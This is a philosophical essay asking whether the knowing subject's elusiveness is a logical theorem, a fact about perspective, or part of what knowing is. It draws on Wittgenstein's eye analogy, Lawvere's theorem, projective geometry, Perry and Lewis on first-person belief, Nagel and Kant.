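# Is the Knowing Subject's Inability to Observe Itself a Theorem of Logic or a Fact about Perspective?

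## What it means to say that the knower cannot observe itself

Philosophers use the term "knowing subject" for whoever or whatever does the knowing, considered as the knower and not as a thing known. The elusiveness of the self is the idea that this subject is never found among the things known. A person who looks inward may find a headache, a memory and a wish, but does not seem to find, in addition, the one who has them. Philosophers from schools that otherwise share little have discussed the idea. David Hume wrote "I never catch myself at any time without a perception" (quoted in Howell 2019). Immanuel Kant, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also denied that introspection presents the self as an object, and Gilbert Ryle titled a section of *The Concept of Mind* "The Systematic Elusiveness of 'I'".

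Why the subject is missing is a separate question. It may be possible to prove that it must be, as mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime number. Or the absence may come merely from having a point of view, just as a photograph leaves out the camera that took it, although another camera could photograph that one. The difference matters because a theorem with the right premises would apply to every possible knower, whether human, animal or machine, while a fact about viewpoint may no longer hold once somebody looks from elsewhere.

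### The eye and its visual field

The best-known statement of the idea is the comparison with an eye in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922). Wittgenstein asks where in the world one could find a "metaphysical subject". An unnamed "you" answers that the case is just like that of the eye and the field of sight. Wittgenstein replies that "you do not really see the eye", and that nothing in the field of sight permits the conclusion that an eye sees it. He then draws an egg-shaped outline with an eye at one end to show a form that the visual field does not have. The comparison goes back to Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote that the eye sees everything except itself, and who held in *The World As Will And Idea* (1818) that the subject is "always the knower, never the known".

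A few lines earlier, Wittgenstein imagines writing a book called *The World as I Found It*. He would have to describe his body and say which limbs obey his will, but he could not mention the subject. Van der Schaar (2024), in *The Tractatus and the First Person*, traces this to a disagreement with Bertrand Russell, Wittgenstein's teacher. Russell had analysed "Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio" as a relation among several objects, including Othello, which makes the person judging a thing in the world with a name. Wittgenstein came to think that this describes judging from the outside. Someone who judges that Desdemona loves Cassio just says "Desdemona loves Cassio", and that sentence contains no term for the speaker. Wittgenstein concludes that the subject is a limit of the world and not a part of it.

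Voltolini (2022), in *The Eye and the Visual Field*, rebuilds the remarks about the eye as a step-by-step argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If one could see the eye relative to the visual field, either inside the field or at its origin, the field would have something like the egg-shaped form of the drawing.
2. The field does not have that form.
3. So one does not see the eye relative to the field.
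4. The metaphysical subject stands to the world as the eye stands to the field.
5. So the subject is not in the world, either as a part of it or as its origin.

Editors disagree about where the eye belongs in Wittgenstein's drawing of the visual field. Luciano Bazzocchi has argued, partly from a letter from Wittgenstein to C. K. Ogden, that it should sit at the origin of the field, not inside it. Voltolini thinks the eye's position matters little, because Wittgenstein was objecting to the outline. A visual field has no visible edge, since nothing visible lies beyond it. It does have an asymmetrical structure, with an above and below and a left and right, and this structure is all the eye contributes.

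The argument depends mostly on step 4, the likeness between eye and subject, and Wittgenstein gives no argument for it. (The "you" who proposes the comparison may even be someone he means to correct.) The claim about the eye is also weaker than it looks, because people can see their own eyes in mirrors. Voltolini imagines a head with a trunk that ends in a second eye, turned back to look at the first. Wittgenstein himself, in the later *Philosophical Remarks*, imagines an eyeball behind a window, which its owner can see in a mirror. He asks how he could tell that he saw the world through the pupil of that eyeball, and answers that he would tell in much the same way as if he were looking through the window or a hole in a board. Presumably he could cover it and notice the scene go dark.

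So an eye can be one of the things its owner sees. This leaves a narrower claim, that a view has an origin and the origin is not another thing in front of the viewer. Even this depends in part on what viewers happen to be like. Wittgenstein remarked that his idea of space stretching out behind him came from his ability to turn round, and that without the feeling of this ability the idea would be essentially different. Voltolini concludes that some features of the visual field are necessary given the kind of perceiver one is, but that one might have been another kind.

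### Four claims under one name

Howell writes of philosophers who support "a version of the elusiveness thesis", and the word "version" is needed. People have used the eye, or the thought behind it, in support of at least four claims:

1. The present-act claim: a subject is never the object of the act of knowing that it is now performing.
2. The no-inference claim: nothing in experience allows one to conclude that there is a subject who has it.
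3. The self-description claim: no subject can represent itself completely.
4. The self-prediction claim: no subject can predict itself completely.

Any of these can be taken for the elusiveness claim, the claim that a knowing subject cannot be an object of its own knowledge, but they have different supporters and opponents.

Schopenhauer held the strongest form of the present-act claim, that the subject is never known at all. On a more modest version, a person can know now what she was thinking a second ago, but a thought cannot observe itself as it occurs. Defenders of this version can still accept that people are self-aware. According to the PhilPapers guide to the literature, Johann Gottlieb Fichte and Sydney Shoemaker argued that treating self-consciousness as a kind of perception leads to a regress. The guide contrasts the perceptual view with one on which people are aware of themselves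 "as subject", which differs from perceiving an object that happens to be oneself. If this view is right, the present-act claim is true but less alarming than it sounds.

The no-inference claim extends Wittgenstein's remark about the field of sight to experience in general. Phenomenologists, who study experience as the person having it lives through it, oppose the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, they find in every experience a quality of "mineness", meaning that the experience comes, at least tacitly, as one's own. Someone who agrees does not need to infer a subject, because every experience already comes with one. But a follower of Hume could grant that experiences have this quality and still ask why it requires an owner over and above the experiences. That question divides the two sides more than any report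 of what introspection finds.

The self-description claim rules out only complete self-knowledge, and it does not single out the subject as the part that must stay hidden. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, defends a claim of this type, that a sufficiently rich physical or formal system cannot express all of its own properties. The self-prediction claim concerns the subject's knowledge of its own future actions. A diner who cannot say what she will order until she has read the menu faces a similar limit, though she may simply lack information.

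A thermostat shows how much these claims differ. Suppose that a wall thermostat has a sensor on its own circuit board and displays the board's temperature, 31 degrees. It represents itself in an ordinary sense, but not completely, since the display leaves out the charge in the battery, the wear on the relay and the program in the chip. Partial self-representation is therefore easy, and the claim that it is impossible is false. The example does not count against the self-description claim, because the thermostat's representation of itself is incomplete, or against the present-act claim, because the display shows a reading that the sensor took a moment before.

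One might object that a thermostat knows nothing, and certainly not that the board is *its* board. At best, it has information about the board without knowing that the board is its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* illustrates the same distinction with Oedipus, who knew of a prophecy that the son of Laius and Jocasta would kill Laius, and only later learned that he was that son. The objection is fair, but it concerns what it takes to think of oneself as oneself. It does not help prove a limit on how much of itself a system can represent.

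A system can predict itself without describing itself, or the reverse. A pedestrian signal on a fixed timer correctly counts down to its own next change but contains no description of its wiring. A Geiger counter could contain a complete description of its components and still be unable to forecast its next click, because that depends on an atom outside it. The no-inference claim is also separate, since a subject can be absent from the contents and still be inferred from them. *The World as I Found It* never mentions the subject, but a stranger who reads it will still conclude that somebody wrote it. Wittgenstein would answer that the stranger has inferred a human being, with a body and a psychology, and that the "philosophical I" is neither of these. He may be right, but then the claim concerns something much thinner than the person who wrote the book.

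The claims are not entirely independent. If the present-act claim is true, no single act can represent the subject completely, because a complete representation would have to include that act. This leaves open whether a stored description, built up over many acts, could be complete.

### Theorem, viewpoint, or the nature of knowing

When someone says that the subject *cannot* observe itself, the word "cannot" may have any of three sources.

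The claim that the knower cannot observe itself may be a logical result, meaning a conclusion that follows by proof from premises that every possible knower satisfies. It may also be a perspectival fact, one that holds because something represents the world from a particular point of view. For example, when a map application centres the screen on the phone, the blue dot for the phone stays in the middle however far its owner walks. This is due to how the map displays things, not to anything about the phone. Perspectival facts need not be accidental, since the dot has to be in the middle as long as the application centres the map in that way.

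Alternatively, the "cannot" may come from what knowing is. Nobody can know that Paris is in Spain, because one can know only what is true. This impossibility does not depend on anyone's point of view. It also does not follow from formal logic alone, since "Nobody can believe that Paris is in Spain" has the same form and is false. Schopenhauer's claim is of this kind. He held that subject and object are two halves of everything anyone is aware of, and that each has meaning only through the other. On his view, never being an object is therefore part of what it is to be a subject.

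Wittgenstein would not have made this a separate category, because in the *Tractatus* he recognises only logical necessity and logical impossibility. But he used "logical" broadly. He thought it logically impossible for two colours to be at one place in the visual field, because the structure of colour excludes it, even though "this point is red and this point is green" is not a formal contradiction like "this point is red and this point is not red". So calling the subject's absence logical in his sense leaves open whether anyone could prove it formally.

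It is also unclear whether Wittgenstein meant the absence to be perspectival. Voltolini reads the visual field as entirely perspectival. Van der Schaar denies that the first person of the *Tractatus* introduces a point of view, because it has no traits that would distinguish one subject from another. If van der Schaar is right, an account based on viewpoint could be correct about eyes and still miss what Wittgenstein meant.

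We can sort arguments in this area by asking whether every possible knower satisfies the premises and whether the conclusion is about the knowing subject.

The following argument is sound but fails both tests. A knower with only ten distinguishable states cannot have a different state for each of eleven situations, so at least two situations must share one. This limit does not apply to a knower with eleven states, and showing that every knower must have a fixed, finite number of states would take a further argument. The conclusion is also not about the subject. A cabinet with ten drawers cannot hold eleven files in separate drawers, and the proof is the same whether or not the knower is itself one of the eleven situations. The proof therefore does not explain why the subject seems to be missing.

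Wittgenstein's comparison of the knower to an eye that does not appear in its own visual field also fails as a proof. An optician can examine the eye, and some possible knowers have no eyes and perhaps no location. The comparison illustrates the claim, but the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

### Functions, relations and representation schemes

The attempts at proof use a small stock of mathematical ideas.

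A *function* is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input, such as the rule that takes each person to his or her year of birth. A *relation* holds or fails to hold between things taken in pairs, as "is a sibling of" does. An *irreflexive relation* is one that nothing bears to itself, such as "is taller than". Not all relations are irreflexive, since everyone is the same age as himself and some people, though not all, admire themselves. Making the present-act claim amounts to saying that "is now knowing" is irreflexive when it relates a subject to what it knows, and this does not follow merely from the fact that knowing is a relation.

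A *fixed point* of a function is a value that the function sends to itself. For example, to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32. This function has a fixed point at −40, because −72 + 32 = −40. Some functions have no fixed point, such as the one that swaps "yes" and "no". A function like this can exist only if there are at least two possible values, because when there is only one, the only available function sends that value to itself.

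A *representation scheme* is a rule that assigns to each state of a system what that state represents. The sign on a hotel door has two states, and under the hotel's rule one side means "do not disturb" and the other means "please clean the room". The sign would mean something else under another rule, so physical state alone never determines what a system represents.

The most relevant schemes here are those in which the same things represent and are represented. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) defines representation in such schemes. Let X be a collection of things, and let g(x, y) be the value that x assigns to y. Then x represents a property p of the members of X if p(y) = g(x, y) for every y in X.

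Suppose that three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each write down which of the three they would trust with the office keys. Ana writes yes for herself, no for Ben and yes for Cleo. So g(Ana, Ben) is "no", and Ana's list represents the property that she and Cleo have and Ben lacks. Each colleague also answers about themselves, and g(Ana, Ana) is Ana's answer about herself. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible lists, and three colleagues can write at most three of them. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) sets out the mathematician William Lawvere's theorem that if the members of a collection could represent every such pattern, then every function from the set of possible answers to itself would have a fixed point.

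## The subject as a point of view: projection and first-person thought

If the subject is missing only because knowers have points of view, we should be able to say exactly what a point of view is and what it leaves out. One account, from geometry, treats a view as the projection of a scene through a single point. On another, from the philosophy of language, having a point of view means being one particular individual in a world, the one a thinker calls "I". We can prove that something is missing on either account, but it is harder to say what the proof has to do with knowing.

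### The pinhole camera

A pinhole camera is a box with a small hole through which light falls on a flat screen. Let the hole, or "centre", be the point (0, 0, 0), and let X measure distance to the right, Y upwards and Z in front. In a real camera the screen is behind the hole and the picture is upside down, so geometers usually imagine the screen in front of the hole, at a distance (the focal length) of 1.

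The image of a point in the scene is where the straight line from that point to the centre crosses the screen. By similar triangles, the point (X, Y, Z) has its image at (X/Z, Y/Z). The top of a flagpole at (2, 1, 4), for instance, appears at (0.5, 0.25).

The centre has no image on a screen of any shape. The formula gives 0/0, which has no value, because a point's image depends on the line joining it to the centre, and it takes two different points to fix a line. The point (1, 0, 0), level with the hole and one unit to its right, also has no image on the flat screen, but only because the line from it to the centre runs parallel to the screen. That line would meet a round screen surrounding the hole.

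A camera can image its own centre indirectly, with a mirror. If a flat mirror at Z = 3 faces the camera, the reflection of a point at depth Z lies at depth 6 − Z. The reflection of the centre therefore lies at (0, 0, 6) and appears at (0, 0), the middle of the picture. A second camera two units behind the first would also have the first camera's centre in the middle of its picture. So although every camera lacks a direct image of some point, some camera can image any given point directly.

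The centre's absence from the picture is therefore both a fact about perspective and a theorem. But the theorem is of a different kind from Lawvere's, which belongs to a family of proofs called diagonal arguments. These apply each item on a list to itself and then change every result. In the example of the three colleagues and the office keys, that would mean taking Ana's answer about Ana, Ben's about Ben and Cleo's about Cleo, and changing each one. The camera proof has no such step. The projection applies to points, and the centre is the point where the construction fails.

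The theorem is about a place, the centre of projection, and nothing needs to occupy it. A Renaissance street scene in correct perspective has a centre of projection somewhere in front of the canvas, and the proof holds for that point whether a visitor's eye is there or the gallery is empty.

The camera theorem also does not cover every way of representing a scene. An architect who draws a floor plan drops the height of each point and keeps the other two coordinates. This rule gives a result for every point in the building, including the one where the architect stood to measure it. A knower that represented its surroundings this way would have no geometrical reason to leave out its own position. The theorem is sound, but not every possible knower satisfies its premises.

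### Working out where the eye is

Wittgenstein also held that nothing in the visual field lets us conclude that an eye sees it. If the visual field resembles a photograph, this claim looks too strong, because surveyors can work out from a photograph where the camera was.

Suppose that a camera faces the same way as before, but that nobody knows its position (a, b, c). The photograph contains the top of the flagpole, which a surveyor knows to be at (2, 1, 4), and the corner of a bench, which she knows to be at (3, −1, 2). The flagpole appears at (0.5, 0.25) and the bench at (1.5, −0.5). The horizontal positions give two equations:

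2 − a = 0.5 × (4 − c)

3 − a = 1.5 × (2 − c)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1 = 1 − c, so c = 0, and then a = 0. The flagpole's vertical position gives 1 − b = 0.25 × 4, so b = 0. The camera was at (0, 0, 0), the one point that could not appear in the photograph. If the surveyor does not know which way the camera faced, three landmarks may leave up to four possible positions, and a fourth landmark is normally enough to identify the right one.

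Wittgenstein has a fair defence. The surveyor used the positions of the landmarks, which she did not get from the photograph. Without them, she could not tell a flagpole at (2, 1, 4) from one twice as tall and twice as far away, at (4, 2, 8), since both would appear at the same place in the picture. She also assumed that the picture was a photograph, but a graphics program can compute an identical picture of a scene that never existed, without a camera. So the picture alone does not establish that there was an eye or a camera. But hardly any picture establishes anything without background knowledge, and if this is all the no-inference claim means, it applies to the flagpole as much as to the eye.

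A viewer who moves needs less background knowledge. The American psychologist James J. Gibson argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that the light reaching a viewer carries information about the viewer as well as about the surroundings. The nose and brow frame the view, the hands and feet appear in it, and the whole scene flows outwards as the viewer walks forward.

Moving the pinhole camera forward at one unit per second illustrates the flow. The flagpole starts at depth 4, with its image at (0.5, 0.25). After one second it is at depth 3 and its image is at about (0.67, 0.33). After two seconds the image is at (1, 0.5). The images of all stationary objects move away from the middle of the picture, which marks the place the camera is heading for. At the start, the flagpole's image is 0.5 from the middle horizontally and is moving outwards at 0.125 per second. Dividing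 0.5 by 0.125 gives 4, the number of seconds until the camera draws level with the pole. The calculation requires neither the distance nor the speed, but it does assume that the flagpole is stationary. People sometimes make this assumption about objects that are moving, as when a neighbouring train pulls out and passengers feel that their own has started.

Defenders of the no-inference claim will reply that all this concerns an eye, and that Wittgenstein never denied that people can find out about their eyes. I think this reply succeeds. A drone pilot wearing video goggles sees a flow that fits the drone's path while she sits in a field, so she is distinct from the origin of her view.

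But this reply undermines the hope that geometry would explain why the subject is missing. A proof that the point through which the scene is projected has no image shows that the subject has none only if the subject is that point, and in that case the surveyor can find it.

### A projective model of consciousness

Some researchers have tried to link the subject more closely to the geometry. Rudrauf, Williford and others introduced the projective consciousness model in 2017. *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* (Williford, Bennequin and colleagues, 2018) summarises the model and applies it to the self.

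Williford and colleagues begin by describing experience. Things appear in three dimensions, between a point of view and a horizon where parallel lines meet. The point of view usually seems to be somewhere behind the eyes, although in out-of-body experiences it can seem to be elsewhere, and it never appears as a distinct object. Euclidean space, the space of school geometry, has no horizon and no privileged point. The authors conclude that the space of experience must have another structure, and propose three-dimensional projective space, which is Euclidean space with added "points at infinity" where parallel lines meet.

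Mathematicians describe points in this space with four numbers. The point (2, 1, 4) becomes (2, 1, 4, 1), and any multiple, such as (4, 2, 8, 2), stands for the same point. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives back the ordinary coordinates. A change of perspective is a matrix, a 4 × 4 table of numbers that turns each set of four numbers into another.

A simple transformation keeps the first three numbers and replaces the fourth with the sum of the third and fourth. It turns (2, 1, 4, 1) into (2, 1, 4, 5), which is the point (0.4, 0.2, 0.8). Suppose two endless rails run straight ahead, one unit to the viewer's left and one unit to the right. After the transformation, each rail is 0.2 from the middle where its depth was 4, and 0.1 from the middle where its depth was 9. The rails now meet at a horizon at depth 1, so their endless length ahead of the viewer fits within a finite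 depth.

Williford and colleagues use this geometry to explain why the point of view is elusive. A projective space requires an origin of projection outside it, in a space with one more dimension. For the flat screen of the pinhole camera, the origin is the hole, which lies off the screen. For a three-dimensional field of experience, the origin lies outside the field along a fourth dimension, which they treat as an abstract parameter, not an extra direction in physical space. The origin therefore cannot appear in the field as an object and can only be implicit in how the field is arranged.

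This is the camera theorem with one more dimension, and the mathematics is correct. It is less clear that the missing origin is the point of view. The origin is the set of numbers (0, 0, 0, 0), which stands for no point because it gives neither a position nor a direction. Points at infinity also have a last number of 0, but their other numbers still give a direction, as in (0, 0, 1, 0), where the rails originally met. If we measure from the place behind the viewer's eyes, however, that place is (0, 0, 0, 1), which is an ordinary point of the space, and the railway transformation leaves it where it was. Moreover, every matrix sends (0, 0, 0, 0) to itself, so this origin is the same for every perspective, whereas the point of view, as Williford and colleagues describe it, moves when the viewer moves. The matrix does differ from one perspective to another. It is not a point in the field, but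 that does not make it elusive, any more than a map's scale is elusive because it is not one of the towns on the map.

*Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of several such models, points out that this model takes its description of experience both as a set of axioms and as the thing to be explained. That description includes the elusiveness of the point of view. The model usefully gives this elusiveness a precise form, but it does not provide independent evidence that experience has to be that way.

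In the model, an organism also chooses among perspectives to reduce "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. In *The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model* (2018), a hunter who cannot make out an animal considers which viewpoints he could reach and moves to the one most likely to reveal what it is. The same paper uses projective geometry to explain why the Moon looks larger near the horizon. According to *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space*, this explanation yields testable predictions about how strong the illusion should be in different settings. That later paper compares Euclidean and projective geometry as the internal space of an agent that explores out of curiosity. *The Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to emotion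 and social understanding. A rival theorist objects in *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024) that nobody has implemented the model's account of what happens in the brain.

Success with the Moon would be a reason to think that experience is projective in the respects tested, but it would not show that the subject can never be an object in experience. The model gives some reason to doubt that claim, because it allows people to imagine third-person perspectives. Someone sitting at a desk can imagine the room as it looks from the door, with herself at the desk. The origin of her actual view is then a place within the view she imagines.

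### Knowing everything except who one is

A person can see herself clearly and still not know that she is the person she sees. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper.

He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so he must have come to believe something else at that moment. Saying that he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Using a description instead of the name has the same problem. If he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe "I am that philosopher". He might also have shaved or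 gone to a different store, in which case the description would fit nobody while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

What indexicals such as "I", "here" and "now" refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls "I" essential because replacing it with any other term for him would spoil the explanation of his behavior. Philosophers use "first-person content" for what people think when they have "I" thoughts, which a description of the world without "I" seems to leave out.

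Perry adds a version in which he sees a man in a mirror at the end of the aisle, takes him for the messy shopper, and truly says "he is making a mess". Perry does not realise that the man is himself, so he speeds up to catch him instead of stopping. A mirror was enough to give the pinhole camera an image of its own centre, but seeing his own image does not lead Perry to think "I am making a mess".

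Lewis (1979) gives a more extreme example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every truth about their world. Lewis thinks each could still not know which god he is.

By a truth about the world, Lewis means a proposition, and he takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of worlds in which it does. Given this definition, it is easy to prove that truths about the world cannot tell the gods apart:

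1. Let two individuals, a and b, live in the same world, w.
2. A proposition holds for an individual if the world where that individual lives belongs to the set.
3. The world where a lives is the world where b lives, so any set that contains one contains the other.
4. So every proposition that holds for a also holds for b, and someone who knows them all may still not know whether she is a or b.

A small example shows how much propositions leave out. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with two inhabitants each. The four inhabitants can form 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups, counting the empty group. Only four correspond to propositions: nobody, everybody, and the whole population of one world or the other. The other twelve split the inhabitants of at least one world, as "those who live on the tallest mountain" does.

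Lewis therefore suggests that the object of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself. An equivalent method, which Lewis finds in W. V. Quine, uses "centred worlds". Here, a centred world is a world together with one individual in it. Each god knows that he is in w, but not whether his situation is (w, a) or (w, b). If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would gain knowledge without learning any new truth about the world.

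Some philosophers deny that the gods know every such truth. They think that two worlds could be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. If so, there is another world, v, in which the two gods have changed places, and perhaps each god is merely unsure whether he lives in w or v. Lewis replies that telling either god that he lives in w would not help, because w has two mountains and he might be on either one.

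Nothing in the proof concerns knowledge. Two teacups in one cupboard share every truth about their world just as the gods do. To conclude that the gods are ignorant, Lewis has to suppose that they have no other way to tell who they are. He suggests that they may view every part of their world equally well, so they cannot tell where they view it from. Most knowers are not in that position. Lewis also discusses Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library. Reading his own biography does not tell Lingens who he is. But if he learns from his reading that exactly one person in the world is having perceptions like his, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is, because his perceptions let him identify himself as that person.

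*Mary and the two gods* offers another interpretation, that the gods may lack certain abilities to introspect rather than a special kind of information. On either view, a knower can fill the gap. A god who learns that he is on the tallest mountain learns a truth about himself, and knows that it is about himself. The proof limits what a knower can learn from one kind of truth, but does not rule out self-knowledge.

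The same reasoning applies to times. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows exactly what sort of night he is having, from start to finish, and wonders what time it is. He could not learn from a complete record of the night that it is now 3:49. This has some bearing on the present-act claim, because a thinker can have his full history available and still not know where in it his present thought occurs. But he could find out by looking at a clock, so the present moment is not unknowable in principle.

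### Whether "I" is special

In *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) do not accept that first-person thought raises a problem of its own. They hold that perspective is "philosophically shallow", and they retell Perry's supermarket story with Superman as the culprit. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When she realises that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops looking and speaks to him. Her belief and behaviour change, just as Perry's did, but the change has nothing to do with "I".

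This looks like an old problem raised by the logician Gottlob Frege. The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, yet someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is. Any theory of belief has to handle such cases, and Cappelen and Dever think the same treatment will handle the cases of Perry and the gods. Magidor likewise argues that *de se* beliefs, which are beliefs about oneself as oneself, give no reason to amend an otherwise adequate theory. Her main target is Lewis's case for centred worlds.

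Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, also deny that people need first-person thoughts to act. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his belief "I am about to be shot". They think it is enough, to explain the action, that François believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if François ducks.

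François's friends believe and want the same things, yet they do not duck. Cappelen and Dever explain this with an "action inventory", the range of actions that a given agent can perform. François ducking is in François's inventory and in nobody else's, so the same intention leads him to act but not his friends. Cappelen and Dever do not suggest that human beings really work like this, since their argument needs only one possible case. They also imagine a god who pushes François under the table whenever François believes that François is in danger.

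Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, accepts that the supermarket and gods examples do not settle the matter, and offers a better one. A man and a woman are hiking when a bear attacks him. They agree that the bear is chasing him and not her, and that it will maul him unless he curls up. Both want him not to be mauled. He curls up, while she shouts for help.

Ninan argues that the hikers' case brings two natural assumptions about belief into conflict. The first is that people agree when they believe the same thing, and the second is that people who believe and want the same things will, other things being equal, act alike. The hikers agree about everything relevant, yet they rightly do different things. Unlike the shopper in the Superman story, neither hiker has anything left to find out about who is who.

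Cappelen and Dever can reply that other things are not equal, because she cannot perform the action of *his* curling up. Ninan answers that the action to be explained is simply curling up, which both of them can do. I find this convincing, but it shows that a theory of belief has to allow for first-person content, not that an agent without any could never act, so it doesn't rule out the helpful god. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. According to *The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017), Perry and Lewis thought their examples forced us to deny either that different people can always share what they believe or that what they believe is true or false absolutely, and not just for one person.

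Perry's own solution is to separate what someone believes from the state of mind in which she believes it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that makes people say "I am making a mess", but only Perry can have that belief by being in that state. Perry calls this a "metaphysically benign" limit, since it requires no facts that are closed to everyone else. Perry (2022) still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant.

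Cappelen and Dever argue that someone using a fax machine needs to represent only the buttons and their positions, not herself. A reviewer of their book *The Inessential Indexical* replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the user finds the buttons by their direction and distance from her own body, whether or not she has any thought about herself. On this view, perception already involves a perspective, and "I" comes in only when people form thoughts about what they perceive. If this is right, a creature might have a geometrical point of view without any first-person thoughts.

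Whether the sceptics or Ninan are right matters little to the elusiveness claim. If the sceptics are right, a god who does not know which god he is resembles someone who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, and nobody thinks Superman is unknowable. If Ninan is right, first-person thoughts need special treatment in a theory of belief, but people have such thoughts all the time and often know they are true.

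### Whether the missing fact matters

Lewis thinks the omission is harmless. He compares a description of the world without "I" to a portable map that has no dot marking its own location. Unlike a map without the railways, which is faulty, this map misrepresents nothing. It just leaves some questions unanswered, and Lewis sees no "unbridgeable gap" between the knowledge it gives and the knowledge of where one is.

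In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines a complete description of the world from no particular point of view. It covers every person and every experience, including Thomas Nagel and his experiences, but it seems to omit the fact that he is that person. Philosophers can explain that "I am Thomas Nagel" is true whenever Thomas Nagel says it, but he thought this did not explain how a thinker who surveys the whole world, without giving any place in it special importance, can be one small person in it. His answer is that everyone has an "objective self", which treats that person's own experiences as one source of evidence among others and forms a picture of the world with no centre. When Nagel thinks "I am Thomas Nagel", his objective self recognises whose point of view it has been seeing the world from.

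Whether a fact is missing depends on what one wants the description to include. It could list every person along with the first-person sentences that are true when that person says them, so that "I am Thomas Nagel" would appear next to Nagel's name and "I am John Perry" next to Perry's. But it could not mark a single name as "me" and be right for every reader. Similarly, if a bus company hung the same map with the same "you are here" dot at every stop, the dot would be wrong at all the stops but one. A description meant for everybody therefore has to omit such a mark, and this need not hide anything from anyone. Nagel may still find it strange to be someone in particular, but it is hard to say what further information would relieve that sense.

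In *The Situated Self* (2007), Jenann Ismael is more interested in what the dot is for. A traveller can make little use of a picture of the world from no point of view until she connects it, through first-person thought, with where she is standing. She may not need an extra symbol for herself to do this. A sailor who takes compass bearings on two lighthouses can draw two lines on her chart, and her boat is where they cross. Nothing in the bearings marks them as hers. They fix her boat's position because she took them from its deck, whereas bearings copied from another ship's log would fix that ship's position. Perry made a mistake of this kind in front of the mirror when he had an accurate view of the aisle, the sugar and the man with the torn sack but connected it with the wrong shopper.

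## Whether knower and known must be different things

Once Perry recognised himself as the messy shopper, he knew something about himself, and having a point of view did not prevent it. But what he knew concerned a shopper who had been pushing a trolley a moment before. Someone could still hold that a knower, in the very act of knowing, is never the thing it knows, and could try to prove this from what knowing is:

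1. In every act of knowing, a knower knows something.
2. The knower and the thing it knows are different.
3. So no knower knows itself in its own act.

This argument would establish the present-act claim. It has no premises about eyes, bodies or places, so if it is sound, it applies to every possible knower, unlike the proof about the camera's missing centre.

The argument is valid. If a knower knew itself, then by line 2 it would be different from itself, which is impossible. But line 2 also follows from line 3. If nothing ever knows itself, then anything a knower knows must be something else. The two lines are therefore equivalent, and both mean that knowing is an irreflexive relation. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt line 2, so line 2 needs independent support.

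Line 1 gives no reason to think that knower and known must be different things. "Knower" and "known" are roles, and one thing can fill both, as when a candidate votes for herself. Given two people and a relation, we can ask whether each bears the relation to herself and whether each bears it to the other. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible patterns. Formal logic alone permits all 16, and at least one person bears the relation to herself in all but four of them.

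### Kant, Schopenhauer and Natorp

In the *Transcendental Dialectic* of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argues against "rational psychology", the attempt to prove by reasoning alone that the soul is a simple and lasting substance. He accepts that every thought requires a single "I" to hold it together. If each word of a verse were in a different person's mind, nobody would be thinking the verse. But he adds that the "I" that all knowledge of objects presupposes cannot itself be known as one of those objects. Every judgement about this "I" already uses it, so the inquirer can only "revolve in a perpetual circle".

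It is doubtful, as a general principle, that knower and known must be different things. An English grammar written in English relies on the grammar it describes. Someone who knows no English could not use it, but its description of verbs is still true, and English readers can learn from it. Similarly, Kant's circle prevents anyone from working out what the subject is without relying on the subject, but it does not follow that the subject can know nothing about itself.

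Kant has a better reason, which is that knowing an object takes both a concept and an "intuition", roughly something given in experience for the concept to apply to. The "I" of "I think" comes with no intuition of its own. He says people call it simple only because they can say nothing more about it than that it is something. If he is right about knowledge, his conclusion follows, but it rests on a theory that many philosophers reject, not on logic.

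The conclusion is also narrower than the strongest elusiveness claim. Kant allows that people know themselves through inner sense, as a series of thoughts and feelings in time, and through the outer senses, as human beings with bodies. He excludes only knowledge of the self as the one doing the thinking, and he gives a reason not to treat that self as a separate thing. Rational psychologists argued that a thinking being can be thought of only as a subject, and therefore exists only as a subject. Kant replies that they can conclude only that I am always the subject of the judgement when I think about my existence. It does not follow that I exist only as a subject, just as someone who is always the voter on her own ballots can also be a candidate.

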